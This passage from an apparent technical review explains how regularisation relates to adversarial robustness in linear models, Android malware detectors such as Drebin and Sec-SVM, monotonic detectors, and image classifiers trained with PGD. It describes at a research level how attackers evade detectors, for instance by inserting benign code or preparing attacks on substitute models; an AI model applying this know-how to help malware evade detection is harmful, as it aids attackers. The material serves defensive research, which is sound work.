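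Evenness was also a poor guide to security for PDF files. The octagonal machine was more secure than the standard one, although its weights were less even. An attacker who can only increase features lowers the score through negative weights, so the size of the positive weights doesn't matter. For example, the weights (4, 1, −0.5, −0.5) have an evenness of 0.375 and the weights (2, 2, −2, −2) have an evenness of 1, but one added keyword lowers the score by at most 0.5 with the first set and 2 with the second. Against this attacker, limiting the negative weights would make more sense than limiting all of them. Demontis and colleagues accept that the right measure depends on which manipulations are possible.

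Another experiment compared sparse and dense attacks on an image of a handwritten 9, which the attacker wanted the classifier to read as an 8. The ℓ∞ and octagonal machines held up better under the sparse attack, and the standard and elastic-net machines did better under the dense attack, which had an ℓ2 budget. This agrees with the theory, but one image is only an illustration and doesn't give a measured rate.

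The experiments did not include an ℓ∞ attack, which can change every feature by up to a fixed amount and is the attack that the ℓ1 penalty matches. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) later provided some evidence that the ℓ1 machine would do well against it. The paper tested linear classifiers of handwritten digits that were trained on images altered by ℓ∞ attacks. A stronger ℓ1 penalty narrowed the gap between their error on attacked training images and their error on attacked new images. The gap widened as the number of features grew.

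The samples were also drawn at random from each collection, so the training and test mail came from the same period. The tests therefore measure only the effect of the simulated attack and leave out the changes in ordinary spam that a filter would face over the following months.

### When the equivalence holds in regression

The theorem for support vector machines depends on the shape of the hinge loss, which rises at a constant rate once it is positive, and other losses behave differently. Bertsimas and Copenhaver worked out exactly when robust linear regression is equivalent to penalised linear regression, for several kinds of loss and disturbance.

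With absolute error, a shift can raise the loss at the same rate wherever the prediction starts, so even an adversary with a separate budget of ε for each of m examples is equivalent to an ordinary penalty, mε‖w‖\*. With the root of the summed squared errors, the equivalence holds if the adversary has one budget for the whole data table, measured in a matching norm. It fails if the adversary may change every entry by up to λ. The worst-case loss then exceeds the ordinary loss by between λ‖w‖₁ and √m·λ‖w‖₁. For 500 examples, these bounds differ by a factor of about 22.

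Tuning the penalty strength may not close this gap. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that when the equivalence fails, the robust and penalised problems may share no solution, whatever the strengths. A designer who wants protection from that adversary has to solve the robust problem itself.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) studied the case of squared error with a separate budget in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. This is adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst permitted version of each training example. For a linear model, the objective becomes

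(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + ε‖w‖\*)².

Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, plus 2ε‖w‖\* times the average absolute error, plus ε²‖w‖\*². The middle term makes the penalty grow with the model's errors, so shrinking the weights lowers the loss more when errors are large.

For a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, the adversarial objective is (|1 − w| + ε|w|)². Its minimum is at w = 1 for every ε below 1 and at w = 0 for every ε above 1, whereas an ordinary squared ℓ2 penalty gives w = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows.

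Ribeiro and colleagues proved a general version of the first half of this behaviour for the case with more features than examples. Adversarial training gives the same model at every attack budget up to a threshold that can be computed from the data. That model has the smallest dual norm among those that fit the training data perfectly. At a sufficiently large budget, all the weights are zero.

With fewer features than examples, adversarial training can give the same solution as ridge regression (squared ℓ2 penalty) or the lasso (ℓ1 penalty), but only if the features are symmetrically distributed with mean zero and the budget is suitable. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features, the weights under ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso as the penalty varied.

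A mismatch between the model's norm and the attacker's can increase error under attack. In regression, if a model has the smallest ℓ2 norm among those that fit the data but the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget, the bound on the extra error under attack grows with the square root of the number of features. This parallels the four-feature example, where the ranking of the filters depends on whether the attacker's budget is ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

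### Results from 2025 and 2026

The shared and separate budgets turn out to be two ends of one family. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) show this for squared error in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*. They let the budget tᵢ vary between examples and take the worst case of

(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖\*)²,

subject to a limit on the ℓp norm of the list of budgets, with p between 2 and infinity. At p = ∞, every example has the same separate budget, which gives adversarial training. At p = 2, the examples share a budget, and the objective is the square of

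(root mean squared error) + ε‖w‖\*.

For an ℓ∞ attacker, this is the square-root lasso, a variant of the lasso that uses the root of the mean squared error.

Suppose two examples have errors of 0 and 2, and ε‖w‖\* = 1. Without an attack, the mean squared error is 2. With separate budgets, the worst errors are 1 and 3, which raises it to 5. With a shared budget, the adversary uses all of it on the second example and raises the mean squared error to 5.83. The shared budget was the milder assumption in Xu and colleagues' comparison because it limited the total of all the shifts. Here it limits their root mean square, so an adversary can shift some examples less and others more.

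Stefansson and colleagues proved that a designer using any penalty in the family, not just the two at its ends, can choose the budget that gives the best error bounds without knowing how noisy the labels are. This is not true of the ordinary lasso. With a suitable budget, the error on the training inputs falls at least as fast as 1/√n for every p in the range.

Adversarial training also has a simple interpretation while it is still in progress. For a linear regression with Gaussian inputs and an ℓ2 attacker, *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) writes the adversarial loss as

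R + ε√(2/π)·‖w‖₂·√(2R) + ε²‖w‖₂²/2,

where R is half the mean squared error. Its gradient is that of ridge regression with a learning rate and a penalty strength that change during training. The coefficient that shrinks the weights is ε² + ε√(2/π)·√(2R)/‖w‖₂. With ε = 0.1 and a weight norm of 1, this is about 0.09 when the root mean squared error is 1, and 0.018 when it has fallen to 0.1. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the weights strongly while the fit is poor and relaxes as it improves, whereas a fixed λ applies throughout.

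*Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for the kind of problem Tikhonov studied, where the task is to reconstruct a signal from indirect, noisy measurements. For a class of linear reconstruction methods, adversarial training with a budget equal to the noise level is a valid regularisation scheme. As the noise goes to zero, the reconstruction converges to the right answer, provided the training signals have a finite average squared size.

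### Linear classifiers trained on attacked inputs

For classifiers such as detectors, the exact results need stronger assumptions about the data. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) assumes two classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution. Finding the most robust linear classifier is then essentially linear regression with a penalty on the dual norm, and the penalty strength is proportional to the attacker's budget.

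A designer can also combine training on attacked inputs with a penalty. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) compared penalties for linear classifiers trained this way, each with its best λ. Under ℓ∞ attacks and with few training examples per feature, the matching ℓ1 penalty had the lowest error. Its advantage came from leaving fewer correctly classified inputs close enough to the boundary for an attack to flip. Whether it beat the ℓ2 penalty depended on the size of the attack and the amount of data. The choice of penalty therefore still matters when training on attacked inputs, at least when data are scarce.

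Stronger protection can also reduce accuracy more for one class than for the other. In the Gaussian setting, a larger budget shrinks the weights more and widens the accuracy gap between the two classes. A detector's two classes are bad and harmless inputs, so a designer who raises the budget should measure the detection rate and the false positive rate separately, on both unattacked and attacked inputs.

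## Drebin: an Android malware detector with capped weights

The spam and PDF filters in those tests use at most 200 features. Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps that Daniel Arp and colleagues published in 2014, can extract more than a million from a large collection of apps, yet it is light enough to run on a phone. Researchers have attacked and modified it many times, so it is a good test of whether evenly spread weights help with real software.

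### What Drebin reads

An Android app contains a manifest, which lists the app's components and the permissions it requests, and a file of compiled code. Drebin reads both without running the app. The manifest provides hardware requirements, permissions, component names and the events the app responds to, while the code provides sensitive system calls, the permissions those calls use, and network addresses. Each extracted string is a feature, set to 1 if an app contains it and 0 if not. A linear support vector machine scores these features, and Drebin flags the app if the score is 0 or more.

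*Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (Melis, Maiorca and colleagues, 2018) lists the features that influence these scores most. One is the permission to send text messages, which 53.9% of the malicious apps in the Drebin collection request, compared with 3.2% of the benign ones. The collection has 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, so a detector that relied on this permission alone would catch about 3,000 malicious apps and raise about 3,900 false alarms.

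Drebin therefore needs many other features, and some are very rare. For one malicious app, three component names supplied 29% of the total influence on the score, although each occurs in only 0.04% of the malware, or about two apps. The spam filter relied on "Tuesday" in much the same way. These names probably do identify a malware family, but if they change, a detector that relies on them has little other evidence to use.

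### Weights inside a box

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, kept Drebin's features, hinge loss and squared ℓ2 penalty, and added limits on the weights. Their detector, Sec-SVM, minimises

½‖w‖₂² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·scoreᵢ), subject to l ≤ wⱼ ≤ u for every feature j.

The bounds limit sparse attacks for the same reason an ℓ∞ penalty does. Demontis and colleagues preferred bounds to a penalty because a designer can set different bounds for features that are easy to manipulate and those that are hard to. In their experiments, though, every feature had the same lower and upper bounds.

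The penalty and the bounds together amount to a Gaussian prior set to zero outside a box, subject to the reservations about hinge loss that apply to any support vector machine. If the variance is 1 and the box runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the density at the edge is still 88% of the density at the centre. Under this prior, all weights inside the box are therefore almost equally plausible, and weights outside it are impossible. Without the bounds, 62% of weights drawn from this Gaussian would lie outside the box, so the bounds affect the prior far more than the bell shape does.

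No amount of data can push a weight past its cap, because the prior is zero beyond the cap and so the posterior is too. An ℓ∞ penalty only discourages a large maximum weight, so strong evidence can still raise it. In the one-word spam filter, the Gaussian prior gave weights of 0.40, 0.88 and 2.43 after one, three and 30 spam messages. With a cap of 0.5, the weights would be 0.40, 0.50 and 0.50, so the last 27 messages would not change the weight.

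With many features, the detector can make up for the cap by using more of them. The hinge loss still penalises any malicious app that scores below 1, so if no single feature can contribute that much, the detector needs several to avoid the penalty. The cap can therefore make evasion harder, because an attacker may have to change more features.

The prior makes more sense as a belief about attackers than as a belief about apps. Attackers will change whichever features carry the largest weights, so the training data overstates how useful those features will be later. The prior is hard to defend as a belief about apps because some permissions are well known to be far more informative than others.

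### Training and choosing the bounds

The training procedure is ordinary gradient descent with one extra step.

1. Take a random subset of the training apps and compute the gradient. For the weights, this is w minus C times the sum of y·x over the apps in the subset whose y·score is below 1.
2. Move the weights against the gradient. The steps get smaller as training goes on, and a short search adjusts the size of each one.
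3. Replace any weight above u with u, and any weight below l with l.
4. Update the constant b in the same way, but without bounds. Stop when the objective hardly changes, and otherwise go back to the first step.

In an example with two weights, the weights start at 0.45 and −0.20, the bounds are ±0.5, C = 1 and the step size is 0.1. If the subset contains one malicious app that has both features and scores below 1, the gradient is (−0.55, −1.20) and the step moves the weights to (0.505, −0.08). Clipping then gives (0.50, −0.08), the nearest point inside the box. The objective and the box are both convex, so the procedure can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

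For the bounds, Demontis and colleagues tried upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with lower limits of −0.1, −0.5 and −1. By five-fold cross-validation they chose the pair with the highest value of

detection rate + 0.01 × average detection rate under simulated attack,

with both rates measured at 1% false positives. The simulated attacker knew every weight and could add or remove features, and the average covered attacks of increasing size.

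Because the multiplier is only 0.01, a pair of bounds could not be selected if it lowered ordinary detection on the validation data by more than one percentage point, however well it withstood attack. The researchers fixed C at 1 for every detector because changing it had little effect on accuracy, except that high values caused overfitting. A smaller C would have strengthened the ℓ2 penalty, which also evens out weights to some extent, but they did not test how much that alone would have helped under attack.

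### Two changes and fifteen changes

In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues drew 60,000 apps at random from the Drebin collection. They trained on half of these and reserved the other half as data for simulated attackers with limited knowledge of the detector. The remaining 66,944 apps formed the test set. For speed, they kept only the 10,000 features whose frequencies differed most between malicious and benign apps.

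The experiments compared the capped detector with the original and with an older method of evening out weights. The older method averages 50 support vector machines, each trained on a random 80% of the apps and half the features. On unattacked apps, the averaged detector did best, catching more than 96% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. The original and capped detectors did slightly worse, and a capped detector that read only the manifest did considerably worse.

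Against an attacker with full knowledge, the original detector's detection rate fell to 60% after two changed features, and the capped version's fell to the same rate after fifteen. That is 7.5 times as many changes, though Demontis and colleagues describe the improvement as about ten times. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the original, about 1 in the averaged detector and 0.5 in the capped one, so the worst single change did a fifth as much damage to the capped detector as to the original.

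The selected bounds also allowed larger positive weights than negative ones, so the simulated attacks on the capped detector tended to remove features that indicate malware, while those on the original mostly added features that indicate a benign app. This matters in practice because malware usually needs the functions that reveal it, and removing them carelessly can break it.

The cap also helped against an attacker who had to train a substitute detector on similar apps. A third attacker knew only which features Drebin used and changed malicious apps to match the statistics of benign ones. This attack needed more changes to have the same effect, but after many changes the two kinds of app had nearly the same feature vectors. A detector has to give identical vectors identical scores, so no choice of weights can help at that point. Demontis and colleagues attributed this to the features and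 concluded that designers need ones that are harder to manipulate.

### Detectors that ignore signs of innocence

If an attacker can add features but not remove them, only negative weights help the attacker. Adding K features lowers the score by at most K times the size of the most negative weight. Fifteen additions can therefore lower the score by at most 7.5 if the lower bound on weights is −0.5, and by at most 1.5 if it is −0.1. If the lower bound is 0, additions can't lower the score at all. That bound corresponds to a Gaussian prior with its negative half removed, under which a feature can be evidence of malware or have no effect, but can't be evidence that an app is benign.

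Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. A classifier is monotonic if raising any feature's value can never lower its output. A linear detector with non-negative weights is monotonic, and more complicated models can be too. Theirs was a sum of many decision trees, with limits on each branch so that a higher feature value never led to a lower score.

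The guarantee depends on choosing suitable features. A malware author can easily strip a digital signature from a program but would struggle to obtain one from a trusted company, so a missing signature is safe to use as a sign of malware. Network addresses are easy to change in either direction, so Incer and colleagues discarded them. They kept eight of an earlier detector's 13 feature categories.

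The monotonic detector caught 62% of malware at a 1% false positive rate on a collection of more than a million programs. This was about 13% less than an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features caught, a drop the paper calls "the cost of security". The drop combines the effects of two restrictions, because the ordinary classifier could use signs that a program was benign and also had the features discarded for the monotonic detector.

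A small example shows why requiring non-negative weights reduces accuracy. Suppose a detector adds 2 to an app's score for permission to send texts, subtracts 2 for features typical of messaging apps, subtracts 1 from every score, and flags apps that score above zero. A harmless messaging app has both the permission and the features, so it scores −1 and passes. A malicious game that sends texts has only the permission, so it scores +1 and is flagged, but its author can evade the detector by adding the messaging features. With non-negative weights, the messaging app must score at least as high as the game, so the detector can't flag the game without also flagging the messaging app.

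Such conflicts seem to be common. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) estimate in *More Is Never Less* that they arise for 32% of Android malware when a monotonic detector reads only 10,000 features, because a benign app can contain everything the detector sees in the malicious one. The share falls to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% with every string in the app. Increasing the number of features from 10,000 to 100,000 also raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of most of the monotonic detectors they tested, though not of the linear one.

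The constraint seems hard to avoid for anyone who wants a full guarantee. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), there are two ways to build a robust detector, either by using only features that attackers find hard to change or by applying a monotonic classifier to features that attackers can only increase. The paper also proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one applied to suitably processed features. Attackers can still evade monotonic models by removing malicious features, as Microsoft points out in its account of them.

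### From feature counts to working apps

Demontis and colleagues simulated their attacks by switching entries in a feature vector between 0 and 1. They followed some constraints of real software, such as never removing anything from the manifest, but they did not build the modified apps. These simulations can overstate what an attacker can do, because some vectors correspond to no working app. The number of changed entries can also overstate the attacker's effort, since one piece of borrowed code may add many features at once, and changing fifteen features may therefore take fewer than fifteen separate edits.

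*DeepTrust* (2025) says that Android malware detection had no well-principled evaluation under attack or in real use. It describes ELSA-RAMD, an open competition benchmark, as the first to compare Android detectors under the same assumptions about attackers.

Herzog and colleagues simulated attackers who insert pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones. An attacker could insert up to 100 pieces in an app, drawn from a bank of 33,280 that lists every feature each piece adds, including side effects. The researchers computed the results from these recorded effects, so this is still a simulation, but its unit of effort, one inserted piece, is much closer to what an attacker would have to do.

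The experiment used 224,965 apps from Google's store. Each detector was trained on the apps from 2021 and then updated every month with labels for 400 new apps, mostly those whose classification was least certain. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives the F1 score, in per cent, which is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged apps that are malicious. The attacker in the last two columns has full knowledge of the detector. In the last column, the attacker modifies every malicious app, and the modified apps also enter the monthly updates.

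| Detector | F1, no attack | Detected malware that then evades | F1 under attack, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Drebin | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Capped, −0.5 to 0.5 | 26.9 | 100% | 5.5 |
| Non-negative, 0 to 2 | 23.6 | 0% | 23.6 |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 38.1 | 100% | 9.1 |
| The same trees, monotonic | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 |

The capped detector gave no useful protection against this attacker. It also did slightly worse than the original against an attacker who inserted pieces at random with no knowledge of the detector. In that test, 68.5% of detected malware escaped the capped detector, compared with 66.8% for the original. This agrees with the four-feature spam example, where spreading the weight stopped helping once the attacker could change most of the features.

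The result is consistent with the earlier improvement from two changes to fifteen. Allowing up to 100 insertions tests whether a detector eventually fails, but gives little information about how much work the first evasion takes. Herzog and colleagues chose the capped detector's weight limits based on its accuracy without an attack, and used the same limit for positive and negative weights. A tighter limit on the negative weights would probably have slowed an attacker who could only add features, though it is doubtful that any limit other than zero would withstand 100 insertions.

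### Malware that changes over time

The F1 scores in the table are low even without an attack. For comparison, a detector that caught 95% of the malware in the Drebin collection at 1% false positives would have an F1 score of about 88%. Part of the difference comes from the labels. In the Drebin collection, an app counts as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flag it and as benign if none does, which leaves out the doubtful cases. Herzog and colleagues' data include these cases, and an app counts as malicious if at least two scanners flag it.

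The order of the apps matters too. Demontis and colleagues split their collection at random, so the detector could train on apps from the same period as the test apps or a later one, whereas a detector in service can train only on past apps. *DRMD* (2025), on a malware detector trained by reinforcement learning, describes how both classes change over time, as developers of harmless apps add functions and malware authors imitate harmless apps and avoid detection. It cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach Google's store and that an average company can examine only about 80 by hand, so fresh labels are scarce. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 years of Android malware, reports that these long-term changes degrade detectors and also cause problems for methods designed to adapt to them.

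Many of the strings that Drebin reads are names or addresses that anyone can invent at any time. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occur in the training year, so a detector with a fixed list of features can't use them. But the list of 10,000 features covered only 28% of a typical app's strings in the training year and still covered 27% afterwards, so new strings are only part of the problem. The meaning of the familiar strings has probably changed as well.

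In this test, without an attack, the capped detector did worse than the original, even though spreading weight evenly across many features might be expected to reduce the harm when one goes out of use. An attacker removes the features with the largest weights, but ordinary change need not affect those features more than others. Capping the weights therefore sacrifices useful evidence for protection that may not be needed.

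### Where robustness stands in 2026

Herzog and colleagues tested twelve existing or adapted detectors alongside their own models. Among those without a monotonicity constraint, the attacker with full knowledge evaded all but RAMDA in more than 95% of cases. RAMDA, a neural network from 2021 designed to resist such attacks, still missed 64% of the malware it had previously detected. The detector from *DRMD* had the highest F1 score of the existing ones, at 43.6%, but under attack it missed all the malware it had previously detected. Updating it with attacked apps cut the attacker's success rate to 26%. Retraining can therefore help a good deal if the operator obtains the right labels, although it did not help the original Drebin.

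Their own detector, MalSets, combines monotonicity with a different way of reading an app. A general text model converts every string, including strings that never occurred in training, into a list of numbers. A small network then turns each list into 200 signals, and the detector keeps only the highest value of each signal in the app. The final score is a sum of these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding a string can raise a maximum but never lower it, so only the last layer needs a sign constraint. Taking the maximum also prevents a large harmless app from looking suspicious merely because it has many weak signals, as can happen when a detector sums over strings.

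MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4%, and no attack based on additions evaded it. Without the sign constraint, the same model reached 48.1%, but the attacker with full knowledge could evade it with 96.5% of the malware it had detected. The constraint thus lowers the F1 score by about a fifth, though the constrained model still does better than the original Drebin did without any attack. The same constraint reduces the linear detector's score by a similar share, about 23%, but leaves it much lower. MalSets therefore seems to do better mainly because of how it reads an app and combines the evidence, rather than because the constraint reduces its score less.

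These figures come from one app store and from the researchers who designed the winning detector, so they need independent confirmation. The guarantee follows mathematically, but it covers only attacks that add features. Herzog and colleagues left out attackers who remove or disguise malicious features, and they warn that someone could poison the training data by adding malicious features to harmless apps.

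## Image classifiers: weight decay and adversarial training

A monotonic malware detector relies on attackers being able to add features but not remove them. An attacker can make any pixel of an image slightly lighter or darker, so restricting the signs of an image classifier's weights gives no such protection. Neural networks also lack the linear score that makes training with some penalties exactly equivalent to training against an attacker. The two approximate methods that have received most attention for images are weight decay, which limits how steeply the network's output changes with its input, and adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked images. Most of the experiments use classifiers of digits, animals or vehicles rather than detectors, but a network that only decides whether to flag an image is open to the same attacks.

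### The input gradient

For a linear detector, the largest possible change in the score is the attacker's budget times the dual norm of the weights. A similar result holds approximately for any classifier with a smooth loss. Write ℓ(x) for the loss on an input x with its true label. The input gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss changes as each feature of x changes, with the classifier's weights held fixed. For a small change δ,

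ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ.

The last term has the same form as w·δ in the linear case, so the same argument applies. An attacker limited to a change of size ε can raise the loss by at most about ε‖∇ℓ‖\*, where the star again marks the dual of the norm used to measure the change.

Suppose the input gradient at some image is (3, −4, 0). An attacker who may change each feature by up to ε = 0.1 picks (0.1, −0.1, 0) and raises the loss by 0.7. If the Euclidean length of the change is limited to 0.1 instead, the attacker picks (0.06, −0.08, 0) and raises the loss by 0.5. If the absolute changes may sum to at most 0.1, the attacker changes only the second feature and raises the loss by 0.4.

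A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, but a network's gradient varies between images, so a network can be robust at one image and fragile at another. The linear approximation to the loss also gets worse as the change to the image grows, because the gradient at x doesn't capture how the loss curves away from x. A small gradient doesn't prove robustness by itself, because rescaling a linear detector changes its gradient but not how hard it is to evade.

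### Weak and strong penalties under attack

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, tested whether stronger penalties shrink the input gradient and make evasion harder. They trained several types of classifier on 784-pixel images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained each type with a weak and a strong penalty, and chose the settings so that the two versions were about equally accurate without an attack.

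| Classifier | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | C = 100 | C = 0.01 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | C = 100 | C = 1 |
| Logistic regression | C = 10 | C = 1 |
| Ridge classifier | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | no weight decay | weight decay 0.01 |

Each classifier trained on 5,900 images, and a white-box attacker then altered 1,000 test images within a Euclidean distance limit. Over ten repetitions, the strongly penalised version of every classifier type had smaller input gradients and a lower error under attack, and the differences were statistically significant.

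Comparing gradients works only between two versions of the same type of classifier. Weakly penalised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable classifier. We would expect this if different training methods put their scores on different scales.

The results on Drebin's Android apps were similar. The attacker could add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps, and Demontis and colleagues measured how many apps evaded detection at a false positive rate of 0.5%. The earlier study of capped weights left open whether a stronger ordinary penalty would help by itself. Comparing C = 100 with C = 0.01 suggests that it does, but doesn't show whether it helps as much as the caps.

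### Attacks prepared on a substitute

An attacker who can't see the detector may prepare the attack on a substitute. With a Euclidean budget, the best change against the substitute points along the substitute's input gradient. To first order, it raises the real detector's loss by

ε‖∇ℓ‖₂ · cos(angle between the two gradients).

In the example above, the real gradient was (3, −4, 0) and a white-box attacker could raise the loss by 0.5. A substitute with gradient (4, −3, 0) has a cosine of 0.96 with the real gradient, and an attack that follows the substitute's gradient raises the loss by 0.48. With a substitute gradient of (5, 0, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss rises by 0.3. The length of the substitute's gradient makes no difference.

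Demontis and colleagues found that strongly penalised substitutes produced better attacks on average than weakly penalised ones, for both the digits and the apps. A weakly penalised classifier changes a lot when it trains on a different sample, so an attack on it partly exploits chance patterns from its training data that the real detector doesn't share. Substitutes trained on a fifth as many images worked about as well.

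An attacker therefore also gains from regularising the substitute, for much the same reason as the designer, though attacks on the strongly penalised substitutes required larger, more visible changes. For poisoning attacks, by contrast, the best substitutes usually had about the same penalty strength as the target.

The robustness of random forests, which combine many decision trees, depended heavily on the type of attack. The digit attack, which changed almost every pixel slightly, evaded them easily. For example, one tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust to the Android attack, which changed only a few features, because a few changes rarely affect enough trees to change the result.

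### How a penalty tilts the boundary

Tanay and Griffin, in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, give a geometric account of why a weak penalty makes a linear classifier easy to attack. Draw a line between the centres of the two classes, and let θ be the angle between that line and the weight vector. If the classes are equally large, the average distance from the training examples to the boundary, counting misclassified examples as negative, is

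½ · (distance between the centres) · cos θ.

This distance is greatest at θ = 0, where the boundary is perpendicular to the line. A tilted boundary passes closer to both centres, so smaller changes can push an input across it.

The penalty affects the boundary's tilt by changing the size of the weights. With a strong penalty, the weights are small and most scores lie close to 0, so nearly every example adds to the hinge loss, and training reduces the total by moving the boundary away from all of them. With a weak penalty, the weights are large and almost all of the loss comes from misclassified examples, so the boundary tilts to fit those few.

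Suppose a training set has 100 positive examples at (1, 0), 100 negative examples at (−1, 0), and one stray positive example at (−0.2, 0.1). A support vector machine with the bias fixed at 0 gives the following results. The last column is the Euclidean length of the smallest change that moves an input from (1, 0) to the boundary.

| C | Weights | Score of the stray example | Smallest change that evades |
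|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.1) | −0.19 | 1.00 |
| 10 | (1, 1) | −0.10 | 0.71 |
| 30 | (1, 3) | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 120 | (1, 12) | 1.00 | 0.08 |

All four classifiers label the 200 ordinary examples correctly and give them the same scores, so a test set of similar examples would not distinguish them. But the last classifier is twelve times easier to evade than the first, because it fits the stray example using the second feature, which is unused in the ordinary data but available to an attacker. The spam filter that memorised a code had the same weakness.

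Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines on each pair of handwritten digits at 81 penalty strengths. Training error was lowest with a weak penalty, the average distance from the images to the boundary was greatest with a strong one, and test error was lowest in between. A designer who picks the penalty strength λ by cross-validation on unattacked images will therefore usually choose a weaker penalty than the one that maximises this distance.

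In a network of rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0, the score is linear within a small region around each image. The weights of that linear function are products of the weights in successive layers, so weight decay tends to reduce the input gradient at every image. Tanay and Griffin trained two versions of LeNet, a small digit-recognition network, with weight decay of 0.0001 and 0.1. The stronger decay reduced test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and attacks on ten sample digits had to change the images more. They cite earlier work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in which an ℓ1 penalty on another kind of network either left more than 5% training error or had no benefit.

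Evidence from only ten digits is weak. Tanay and Griffin also report that weight decay seemed to help less as their models became more non-linear, and they weren't sure whether this problem was superficial or fundamental.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training deals with the attack directly. It chooses the network's weights θ to solve

minimise over θ: Σ max ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), where the maximum is over all changes δ of size at most ε.

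Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived this objective from robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that stay good when the data change within set limits. For some linear models, the robust problem reduces to a penalised one, as with the spam filters. For a network, finding the exact maximum is generally intractable, so they replaced it with a single step along the input gradient.

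Later work mostly uses several smaller steps, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). In the common version for ℓ∞ attacks, each colour value in the image may change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see. The procedure for one training image is as follows.

1. Start from a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient at the altered image, and move each colour value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
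3. If any value has now changed by more than 8, bring it back to 8.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times in all, and then update the network's weights using the altered image.

The objective can be rewritten as the ordinary loss plus a second term,

Σ [max ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) − ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)].

This term is never negative, and for small ε it is approximately ε times the sum, over the training images, of the dual norm of the input gradient, so adversarial training in effect penalises steep classifiers.

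The penalty depends on the training images and their labels, so it doesn't correspond to a prior over weights in the way that an ℓ2 penalty does. Suppose an attacker can lower y·score by 1 in logistic regression. The attack raises the loss by 0.08 for an example with y·score = 3, by 0.62 at y·score = 0, and by 0.97 at −3. The same weights are therefore penalised more when the classifier is unsure or wrong.

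Deep networks have two further problems. PGD may not find the worst change, so training minimises only a lower bound on the loss in the formula. More seriously, the second term measures steepness only around the training images. A linear classifier is equally steep everywhere, so limiting its gradient at the training examples also limits it at new ones. A large network can in effect overfit the penalty by being flat around every training image but steep around new images, in which case it satisfies the penalty without being robust.

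### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this kind of overfitting in every dataset they tried. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs from the random-label experiment, error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while error on attacked training images kept falling. The table gives error, in per cent, on test images under ℓ∞ attacks.

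| Images | Largest change per colour value | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

Over the same stretch of training, error on unattacked CIFAR-10 test images fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, so a designer who watched only that error would have had no reason to stop training.

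Rice and colleagues then compared remedies on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. The simplest was to hold back 1,000 training images, attack them after each pass through the data, and keep the version of the network that did best on them. For the other methods, they trained to the end and used each method's best setting. These methods included cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, mixup, which trains on blends of two images, and adding 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier.

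| Method | Error on attacked test images, final (%) | Lowest during training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| Extra images | 47.1 | 40.2 |

Neither explicit penalty alone came close to early stopping. Penalties strong enough to prevent overfitting made the network underfit, while those weak enough to let it fit the images didn't prevent overfitting. Combining an ℓ2 penalty with early stopping gave 46.4%, hardly better than early stopping alone. Only the extra images brought a clear improvement. The figures in the last column are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the test images to find the lowest point.

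Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in adversarial training. TRADES, a newer training algorithm, had a reported error of 43.4% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end instead of stopping early, its error rose to 50.6%. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping had an error of 42.3% against the same attack on the same architecture.

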